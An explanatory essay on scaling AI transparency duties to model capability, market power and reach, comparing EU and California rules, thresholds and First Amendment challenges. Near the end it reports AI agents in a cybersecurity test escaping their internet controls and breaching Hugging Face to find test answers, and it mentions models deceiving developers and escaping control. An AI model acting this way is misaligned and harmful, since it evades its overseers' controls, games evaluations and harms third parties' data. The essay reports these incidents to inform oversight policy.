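# Scaling transparency obligations for AI developers and systems to their power and reach

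## Disclosure duties and the ways they can be scaled

A disclosure duty, or transparency obligation, is a legal requirement to give specified information to the public, a regulator or users. The European Union, California and other jurisdictions place such duties on companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models and on companies that sell products that use them. The required information ranges from a summary of a model's training data to a report on an accident. Most of these laws require more of some companies than of others. Legislators have sorted companies by the computation used to train a model, by revenue and by number of users. Anyone drafting or evaluating such a law has to decide whether the duty should grow with the model's capabilities, the company's commercial strength or the number of people the model affects.

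### Who, what, to whom and when

A disclosure duty specifies who must disclose what, to whom, and when. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats the content of a disclosure and its audience as the two core issues. It singles out five areas for disclosure: how developers obtain training data, how they manage safety risks, how they guard models against theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. The public knows least about actual use. The 14 large developers graded in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. A law that scales disclosure duties with the number of users would therefore depend on some of the information that companies publish least.

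Bommasani and colleagues lean towards disclosure to the public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens often notice harm before a regulator with few staff does. But for models that companies use in their own AI research, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest giving the public high-level summaries and keeping the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted outsiders. One of their examples is the share of computing power that a company gives to its internal models. An outside evaluator could use that figure to judge how fast the company is automating its research, but rivals who saw it might feel they had to speed up too.

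Developers can be required to disclose information before release, at release, at fixed intervals, on request, or after an event such as an accident. For internal models, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report test scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

One law can require disclosure to several audiences on different timelines. Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, a company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the EU regulator, on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The company must also inform the firms that build on its model. A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it 14 days to answer those firms' requests, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. The public gets a summary of the training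 data.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model such as GPT or Claude is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, as Krywko (2026) puts it in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model can produce useful text or images. A deployed system is a product or service in use that runs on one or more models. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed definitions from academic papers and from official and technical documents, and found that they often blur the boundary between models and systems. They propose that a model consists of the trained numbers and the architecture that arranges them, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for input and output. In this sense, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, an example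 from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence for policymakers. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

The developer that trains a model may not be the company that runs the system built on it. For example, a furniture shop might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries. The shop pays a developer such as OpenAI or Google for access to a model, writes instructions for the chatbot and connects it to the order records. The developer knows the model's training data and how it performed in safety tests, while the shop knows what the chatbot tells customers and how often it gets a delivery date wrong. A law that required training data from the shop, or complaint figures from the developer, would get very little information.

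EU law sets different disclosure duties for models and systems. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), developers must document general-purpose models, and the output of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must be marked in machine-readable form. A Chinese court also distinguished between model and app when it convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court placed the fault with components of the app, not the underlying model, because those components had elicited the material.

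The division is not always this clear. In March 2026 Cursor, which made a widely used coding assistant, had a new model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. When they pressed Cursor, it confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the rest as further training on a large body of code, followed by practice on programming tasks with rewards for good solutions. Cursor was thus both building on another firm's model and developing its own, and neither company alone could have fully explained how Composer 2 was made. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want different duties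 for a model's original developer and for a company that modifies it.

### Capability, market power and reach

Legislators who want to sort models by size have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Training compute is a proxy that measures the effort behind a model, much as hours of study measure the effort behind an exam result. People use it because the thing they care about is harder to measure.

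Disclosure duties can be scaled to capability, market power or reach. Capability belongs to a model. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines it as what a model can reliably do given specified inputs and conditions. For a disclosure law, it includes the harm that the model could cause or help someone to cause. Market power is a firm's ability to act, for instance to raise prices, without losing customers to rivals. Regulators usually approximate it by revenue, spending or market share. Reach belongs primarily to a deployed system, and is the number of people or organisations that use the system or are affected by it. A model has reach through all the systems that run on it.

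*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) examines the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which already separates capability from reach. The definition covers risks that arise from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm.

Moonshot has capable models but not much market power. It was founded in 2023, according to Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026), and KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* put its staff at about 300. In July 2026 it unveiled Kimi K3, which ranked among the top three models on the company's own published tests. In blind comparisons by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end code, which produces the part of a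 website that visitors see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). These results came from the first hours after launch, and early tests can overstate a model's abilities.

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had meanwhile reached $300 million, according to Curry (2026) in *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M*. That is about the scale of the cost of developing one leading system from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Krywko reports that it also planned to publish K3's weights so that other companies could run the model on their own machines. Those companies' customers would add to K3's reach, but Moonshot would have no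 direct way of counting them.

A system can also have enormous reach while relying on another company's model. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced in a joint statement that Apple's next generation of models, which will help power Siri, would build on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple has the phones, the users and plenty of market power. Cursor also had users but was in a weaker position. It competed with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which limited its freedom to set prices, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

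Some very capable models have almost no reach. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. About two months later OpenAI disclosed that it had seen unwanted behaviour from this model during limited, monitored internal use. Any law that classified models by number of users would have put this one in its lowest class, although a regulator might well have wanted to hear about both events.

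Because of cases like these, Bommasani and colleagues advise against sorting companies by general properties such as headcount. Such a test can miss a small developer with an influential model (they cite DeepSeek, another Chinese company) and catch a large firm in another industry that is only trying out AI.

### Four shapes

Once legislators have picked a quantity, they still have to choose how the duty changes with it. To compare the options, suppose that full compliance costs a company $2 million a year and that the quantity is the number of users.

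| Shape of the duty | Cost at 1,000 users | At 5 million | At 9,999,999 | At 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Single cliff at 10 million users | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Ladder with a step every 2.5 million users | $0 | $1 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Sliding scale of 20 cents per user | $200 | $1 million | just under $2 million | $2 million |

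Under a uniform duty, nobody has to sort companies into categories, and no company can escape the duty by staying small. This works well where compliance is cheap and the information matters regardless of who provides it. For example, the EU's rule on marking AI output is uniform because a fake video from an obscure app can deceive people as effectively as one from a famous app. A single standard is harder to set for safety reports, because one that a company of five people could meet would reveal little about the largest developers, and a more thorough one could overwhelm the small company.

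A single cliff exempts the small company entirely. It rests on one threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. US labour law, for example, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. The rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to plan for when a company knows the quantity in advance. But most risks rise gradually, while the law treats companies with 9,999,999 and 10 million users as different in kind. In the table, the user who takes the company over the threshold costs it $2 million, so it has a good reason to stop growing, split its product in two or count its users another way. If many companies do this, regulators will see bunching, an unusual number of firms just below the threshold.

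Using several tiers, each with its own duties, reduces each jump to $500,000. It also lets legislators match the duties to the developer's size, for example by requiring a short public summary in the lowest tier and outside testing in the highest. But legislators then have four thresholds to define, defend and keep up to date.

Tiered duties can depend on more than one measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limits on access to powerful AI, places a system in the highest tier indicated by any of four measures. One of these is capability, for which training compute sets only a minimum that test results can raise. Under such a rule, Kimi K3 could be placed in a high tier for its capability alone, regardless of how much Moonshot earned. If the law instead required a high score on every measure, both K3 and OpenAI's internal model could avoid that tier.

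A sliding scale has no thresholds and suits requirements that can vary in small steps, such as how often a company reports, how many tests it runs or how much supporting documentation it files. Bommasani and colleagues describe something similar for accident reports, with more documentation for more severe incidents. But much disclosure can't be usefully divided. Part of a safety policy, for example, is not much use to anyone. A sliding scale also depends more heavily on accurate measurement. A 5% error in the user count changes every company's duty under a sliding scale, whereas with a single threshold it matters only to companies near the line. A sliding scale therefore gives every company a small incentive to undercount its users.

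### Sorting by judgment and sorting by number

Unless a duty is the same for everyone, someone has to decide where each company or model falls on the scale, and two older bodies of US law do this in opposite ways. In defamation law, judges weigh the circumstances of each case to decide whether a person suing over a damaging falsehood is a public figure, someone so prominent that they can win only by proving that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Securities law, which requires companies to publish information for investors, sorts them mostly by number, such as the market value of shares held by outsiders or the number of shareholders on record. AI legislators can borrow either method by setting a numerical threshold or by using designation, in which a regulator decides, with reasons, that a particular firm or model belongs in a tier. Both bodies of law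 have operated for decades with real money at stake, so lawyers and companies have had time to find the weak points. Defamation law is the looser fit because public-figure status changes what a person must prove in court and doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything, so it is more useful as a guide to sorting companies and models than to deciding what they must disclose.

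## Deciding whether power and reach should raise the duty

Sorting developers into tiers takes effort and invites evasion, so legislators need a reason not to ask the same of everyone. California did ask the same of everyone in AB 2013, a law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that the law applies to individuals as well as organisations, covers free systems and sets no size threshold. The case for a duty that grows rests on four premises:

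1. A company whose acts affect many people owes them an account of those acts.
2. Outsiders can't learn the relevant facts unless the company discloses them.
3. Disclosure does more good when more people are exposed to a model, or when the harm it could do is more severe.
4. Much of the cost of disclosure is fixed, so it weighs less on large companies.

### Why anyone owes disclosure

Many of the people whom an AI system affects never chose it. An illustrator may find that a model imitates her style, and a job applicant may never know that a chatbot summarised his application. This weakens an objection that a company with a hundred million users could raise, that they all chose its product and it did nothing wrong by becoming popular. Even the users' choice counts for less if they can't find out what they are choosing. US judges have similarly linked scrutiny to influence in defamation cases.

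As for secrecy, outsiders can test only released models. They sometimes learn a good deal this way, as users did when they spotted traces of Kimi in Cursor's model. Questions about training data are harder to answer. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model can absorb a text without reproducing it, so a failure to extract the text proves little. Testing also can't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it earned.

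Some of these hidden facts affect how well anyone can judge a model's capability. If the training data contained the questions from a test, the model's score overstates its ability. AI researchers raised this problem in a court brief supporting AB 2013, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). But a small developer's training data is just as hidden as a large one's. Secrecy is therefore a reason to put some duty on every developer, while a larger duty on large developers has to be justified by the benefits and costs.

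### Benefits that grow and costs that don't

A rough formula for the benefit is:

yearly benefit = people exposed × each person's yearly chance of harm × cost of the harm × share of the harm that disclosure prevents

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and one in 10,000 loses $10,000 each year because of its bad advice. Those 1,000 people lose $10 million in total. If publishing error rates would prevent a fifth of the losses, it would save users $2 million a year. At the same rates, it would save only $20,000 a year for a chatbot with 100,000 users.

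A model that almost nobody uses could still have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is again $10 million, and disclosure that prevented a fifth of it would again be worth $2 million. Severity can therefore be a reason to raise the duty, just as reach can.

The second calculation is much less reliable than the first. Complaints and court cases give some idea of how often chatbots mislead people, but experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. If the chance is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the benefit drops to $20,000 and the duty no longer looks worthwhile. Safety-test results are among the few things a regulator could use to judge which figure is closer, which is a reason to require them from developers of very capable models.

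Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year regardless of a company's size. The last column adds a variable cost of 0.1% of revenue, because a larger company has more products to document and more incidents to report.

| Yearly revenue | Fixed cost as a share of revenue | Fixed and variable cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 10.1% |
| $200 million | 1% | 1.1% |
| $2 billion | 0.1% | 0.2% |
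| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.11% |

As a share of revenue, the fixed cost is a thousand times larger for the company with $20 million in revenue than for the one with $20 billion. With the variable cost included, the share is still about 90 times larger. If both companies have a 10% profit margin, the $2 million fixed cost equals the small company's entire profit and a thousandth of the large one's.

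This calculation shows what a company can afford, not whether the public needs the information. A developer's lack of money doesn't make its model less dangerous. It is a good reason to give the developer a simpler form, more time or a subsidy, but a weak reason to let it withhold information about a severe risk.

### What capability, market power and reach each justify

Each of the three quantities supports a duty with its own content, audience and timing.

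A model's capability matters even before the model has users, because someone could steal the model or it could cause harm inside the company that built it. This is a reason to require developers of highly capable models to disclose test results, safeguards and security measures early to people who can assess them, such as regulators and outside evaluators. Such a duty would have covered OpenAI's internal mathematics model even if it had no customers.

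Market power matters because customers who can't leave have little leverage to demand information. A software company that depends on one supplier's model needs to know when the supplier will change it, withdraw it or raise its price. The natural audience for such disclosures is business customers and competition authorities. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that even basic disclosures about training data can help reveal market concentration.

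When many people use a system, small harms that appear only in use can add up. It is reasonable to expect the owner of such a system to regularly publish figures on who uses it, for what, and how often it goes wrong. Pre-release tests can't supply this information, and a small pilot would miss most rare failures.

A law that combined different measures of power and reach into one score would obscure the differences between them. Apple, for example, would score highly for its many customers and might then have to describe the training of a model that Google built. Bommasani and colleagues recommend deciding on the policy goal first, then choosing a threshold that suits it.

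### Whether powerful developers disclose more unasked

Mandatory disclosure would be less urgent if the most powerful developers already volunteered the most information. The best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other US universities have compiled since 2023. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 questions. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and labour that went into a company's flagship model, 30 cover the model itself, and the rest cover its distribution and use. A company gets a point for each question on which it discloses enough. Some companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for six others, partly using an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

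The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, the index's highest score ever. The leading group, made up of IBM and two much smaller firms, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

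The type of customer predicted openness better than power did. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models, according to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This is plausibly because a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, while someone using a free chatbot can't. Thirteen companies are too few to establish this. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to complete a long report.

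The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. It fell partly because the researchers changed the questions and made several harder, but some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped in 2025, even though its overall score was near the top. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Among the companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14.

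So power doesn't reliably lead to openness, and the 2024 improvement didn't last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency. The scores make a good case for compulsory disclosure, but they don't show that large developers are more secretive than small ones, since Midjourney tied with xAI for last place.

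### Small developers and the price of growing

One objection to scaling duties by developer size is that small developers such as Moonshot can build very capable, and so potentially dangerous, models. Legislators can address this by basing safety duties on capability rather than revenue. The fixed cost of compliance matters less here, because $2 million a year is at most 2% of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch.

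The answer doesn't work as well for a company that downloads someone else's model and modifies it. A team of five can do this cheaply and may remove safeguards in the process. Such a team can't afford a full safety report and often lacks the information to write one. Asking it to describe only its own changes and retest the safeguards they might have affected would cost less and cover the new risk.

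Exemptions can also protect the companies that a law is supposed to burden. Suppose that a duty costing $2 million a year begins at $20 million in revenue and that companies earn a 10% profit. A company just below the threshold makes about $2 million a year. Once it crosses the threshold, the duty takes all of that profit, and it must double its revenue to $40 million to earn as much as it did before. Some owners would keep their companies small or sell to a larger rival, and the established companies would face less competition.

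A uniform duty is no easier on newcomers, because they would pay the $2 million from the first day. Raising the threshold helps more. At $500 million in revenue, the same company would make $50 million in profit, and 4% more revenue would pay for the duty. Later evidence from US securities law shows what compliance cost listed companies and how they responded. Safety duties would still have to depend on capability, whatever the revenue threshold.

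### When more documents don't help

A larger duty usually means more documents, which may not leave anyone better informed. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in training data disclosure: between a law's aims and the information it requires, between what it requires and what companies do, and between the disclosure and any change in behaviour.

An illustrator may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her drawings. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets contain copyrighted material. For almost any large model the answer is yes, so the disclosure doesn't help her find out about her own work. She needs a way to check whether a particular image was used, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. Applying AB 2013 more strictly to the largest developers would give her a longer summary, but she still couldn't check for her own drawings.

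Enforcement is no easier. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods in 1994 to check their nutrition labels, which AI policymakers often cite as a model, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and would probably be enforced through California's unfair-competition law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that fears copyright suits may decide that it risks less money by publishing an incomplete summary. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's transparency rules, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Even a uniform duty may therefore need penalties that grow with the company's size.

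People also have to understand the information and be able to act on it. US home buyers can receive 50 different disclosure forms for a federal home loan, and the forms haven't stopped predatory lending. Even people who understand a disclosure can put pressure on a company only if they can switch to a competitor. If every good model trains on much the same scraped text, a customer who objects to the practice has no alternative. Customers of a dominant company are the least able to switch, which weakens the case for using market power to justify more consumer disclosure, though a competition authority could do more with the same facts.

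Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, propose starting from the reader and the decision the information should inform. Neither opposes transparency, and Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations. Shen and colleagues similarly want standard formats and disclosures that journalists, academics and non-profits can interpret for everyone else. This suggests that the higher tiers of a graded law should add information that someone can check and use, whether or not the documents get longer. Their evidence concerns training data, and some disclosures avoid several of these problems. An accident report to a regulator, for instance, has a definite reader who can order a repair.

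### When publication helps attackers

Disclosing details about a highly capable model can be dangerous. One of the index's questions is whether a developer discloses how it prevents theft of its model. The developer can reassure the public at little risk by saying that few employees can access the weights and that an outside firm has tested the controls, but a diagram of its network would help a thief. Similarly, a developer can disclose that its model gives meaningful help with making a biological weapon, but it should share the questions and answers that established this only with people who need them.

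As capability rises, reporting to regulators may have to grow while publication stays level or shrinks. Companies may use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results, and Shen and colleagues doubt that government agencies have enough AI experts to notice. A law can limit this problem by making developers publish a list of what they have withheld, with a reason for each item, and by letting the regulator release anything that doesn't qualify for withholding.

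Publication can also help the defenders. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that described, among other cases, a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Its intended readers included governments, security teams and rival developers, who could look for similar activity on their own systems. Whether to publish a detail depends on who could use it first, which has to be judged for each detail and can't be determined from a capability score.

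### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits such laws. The outcome of a challenge depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

| Test | Where it applies | What the state has to show |
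|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; laws rarely survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Some compelled commercial speech; courts disagree about how much | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

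In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they moderated content in categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial court had allowed the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that the reports weren't commercial speech and blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny. Its judges suggested that a state could still make platforms disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies, but objected that this law made companies address politically contested subjects in the state's terms. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the reporting requirements at issue.

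*xAI v. Bonta* is the first big test for AI transparency laws. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued over AB 2013, California's data disclosure law, as it took effect in January 2026. The company argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the required summaries are factual product information, which its attorney general calls "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). In a brief supporting the law, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues that large developers act as gatekeepers of information about their systems and that transparency laws can break these "information monopolies" (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

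On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He saw the summaries as likely commercial speech because they help people compare products, according to extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). For example, before relying on a model, someone might want to know whether it had trained on certain medical data. But Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" after both sides produced more evidence. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and the duty remained in force. The appeal concerns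 only temporary relief for xAI, but legal experts fear that the reasoning could undo other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts about products and to avoid making companies adopt the state's view of a disputed issue. This advice is hard to follow in a graded law, because the lower tiers typically require facts, such as a list of data sources, while the upper tiers require judgments, such as a developer's estimate of how much harm its model might cause. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it required them to give opinions on harmful content. The top tier of an AI law would be easier to defend in court if it required developers to disclose which tests they ran, the results,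 and the rules they follow when a model fails.

Grading can help a law under *Central Hudson*, since a state that exempts small, low-risk developers can more easily argue that it demands no more than it needs. But the state must also justify the exemptions. If it says that consumers must know about training data and then excuses most of the market, a challenger will question how important that interest is. Requiring reports to regulators doesn't remove the constitutional problem either. The children's-safety reports were for state officials, and the court still treated them as compelled speech.

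## What current AI laws require, and of whom

Most laws that scale AI developers' duties use training compute as the first test. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California, New York and South Korea, and 10²⁵ for the European Union's upper tier. California and New York also have a revenue test, while the EU lets a regulator move individual models into or out of its upper tier. Labelling and chatbot rules cover deployed systems, and most apply to providers of any size.

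### California's two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

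Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue would therefore count as large if a carmaker with $50 billion in revenue owned it. An independent laboratory whose revenue for the year passed $500 million in October would keep its lighter duties until January.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Developers in the lower tier have to include only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Most companies would put nearly all of this in a product announcement anyway.

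The duty to report accidents is more demanding and applies to both tiers. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Developers in both tiers must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

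Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they use outside evaluators, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. They choose their own tests and limits, but must comply with the framework they publish. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

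These public duties begin when a company makes a model available to others, so OpenAI's internal mathematics model would not have required a transparency report while OpenAI kept it in-house. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

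Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This description is close to a published list of what a company has withheld, although a general one will often be too vague for an outsider to challenge.

SB 53 is unclear about whether it covers companies that build on someone else's model, as Cursor did with Kimi. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for both the original training run and any later training, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and another adds 0.3 × 10²⁶. If the second company has to count both amounts, it is a frontier developer. If it counts only its own,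 neither company is covered, even though the finished model is over the threshold.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the lower tier's duties are much less enforceable. Even for the upper tier, the maximum penalty per violation is small compared with the EU's maximum fine, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

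### How the line reached $500 million

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. After the veto, Newsom convened the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 was meant to put the report's recommendations into law.

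An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures. Frontier developers below the threshold had to publish the short transparency report instead of a fuller one.

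The $500 million figure came out of bargaining, but there is a reasonable case for it. At a 10% profit margin, a duty costing $2 million a year would take 20% of the profit of a company with $100 million in revenue, but only 4% for one with $500 million. However, the change lets a developer with revenue between the two figures train a model above 10²⁶ operations and publish nothing about its dangers. Few companies are likely to be in this position for long, since such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Those that are will mostly be start-ups that have raised a lot of money but haven't yet sold much. Moonshot had recurring revenue of $300 million a year when it released Kimi K3, so it would be one of them if K3's training passed the compute threshold.

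Before the September amendments, the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature each year, but only a new statute can change the thresholds.

The California Department of Technology must consider five things: thresholds used elsewhere, the views of interested parties, whether a developer can know in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. None of the five directly concerns how dangerous a model is. Outsiders can check a company's revenue when it publishes audited accounts. Training compute is harder to check because often only the developer knows the figure.

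The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August, the register entry for these reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still listed no filings. One likely subject of the report is capable models that fall below compute thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's then-latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

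### The first year under SB 53

The public can read the frameworks, such as the one Anthropic published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. But the public can't yet see how many accidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of these reports by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports.

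The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own over long periods. The dispute exposes a weakness in holding companies to promises they write themselves, because a developer that commits to a particular test on a particular date takes a legal risk that a less specific competitor avoids.

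A much more serious case followed in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test answers. They accessed five customer datasets.

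It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report this incident under SB 53, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which introduces a bill to strengthen the law. The uncertainty comes from how the law defines a critical safety incident. Theft or alteration of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but five datasets fall far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Someone would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

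According to the committee, amendments in September 2025 narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. This spared developers from reporting every odd result, but it also excluded many near misses, which could help a regulator learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that much of what the public knows about models escaping control in 2026 comes from companies that chose to report it.

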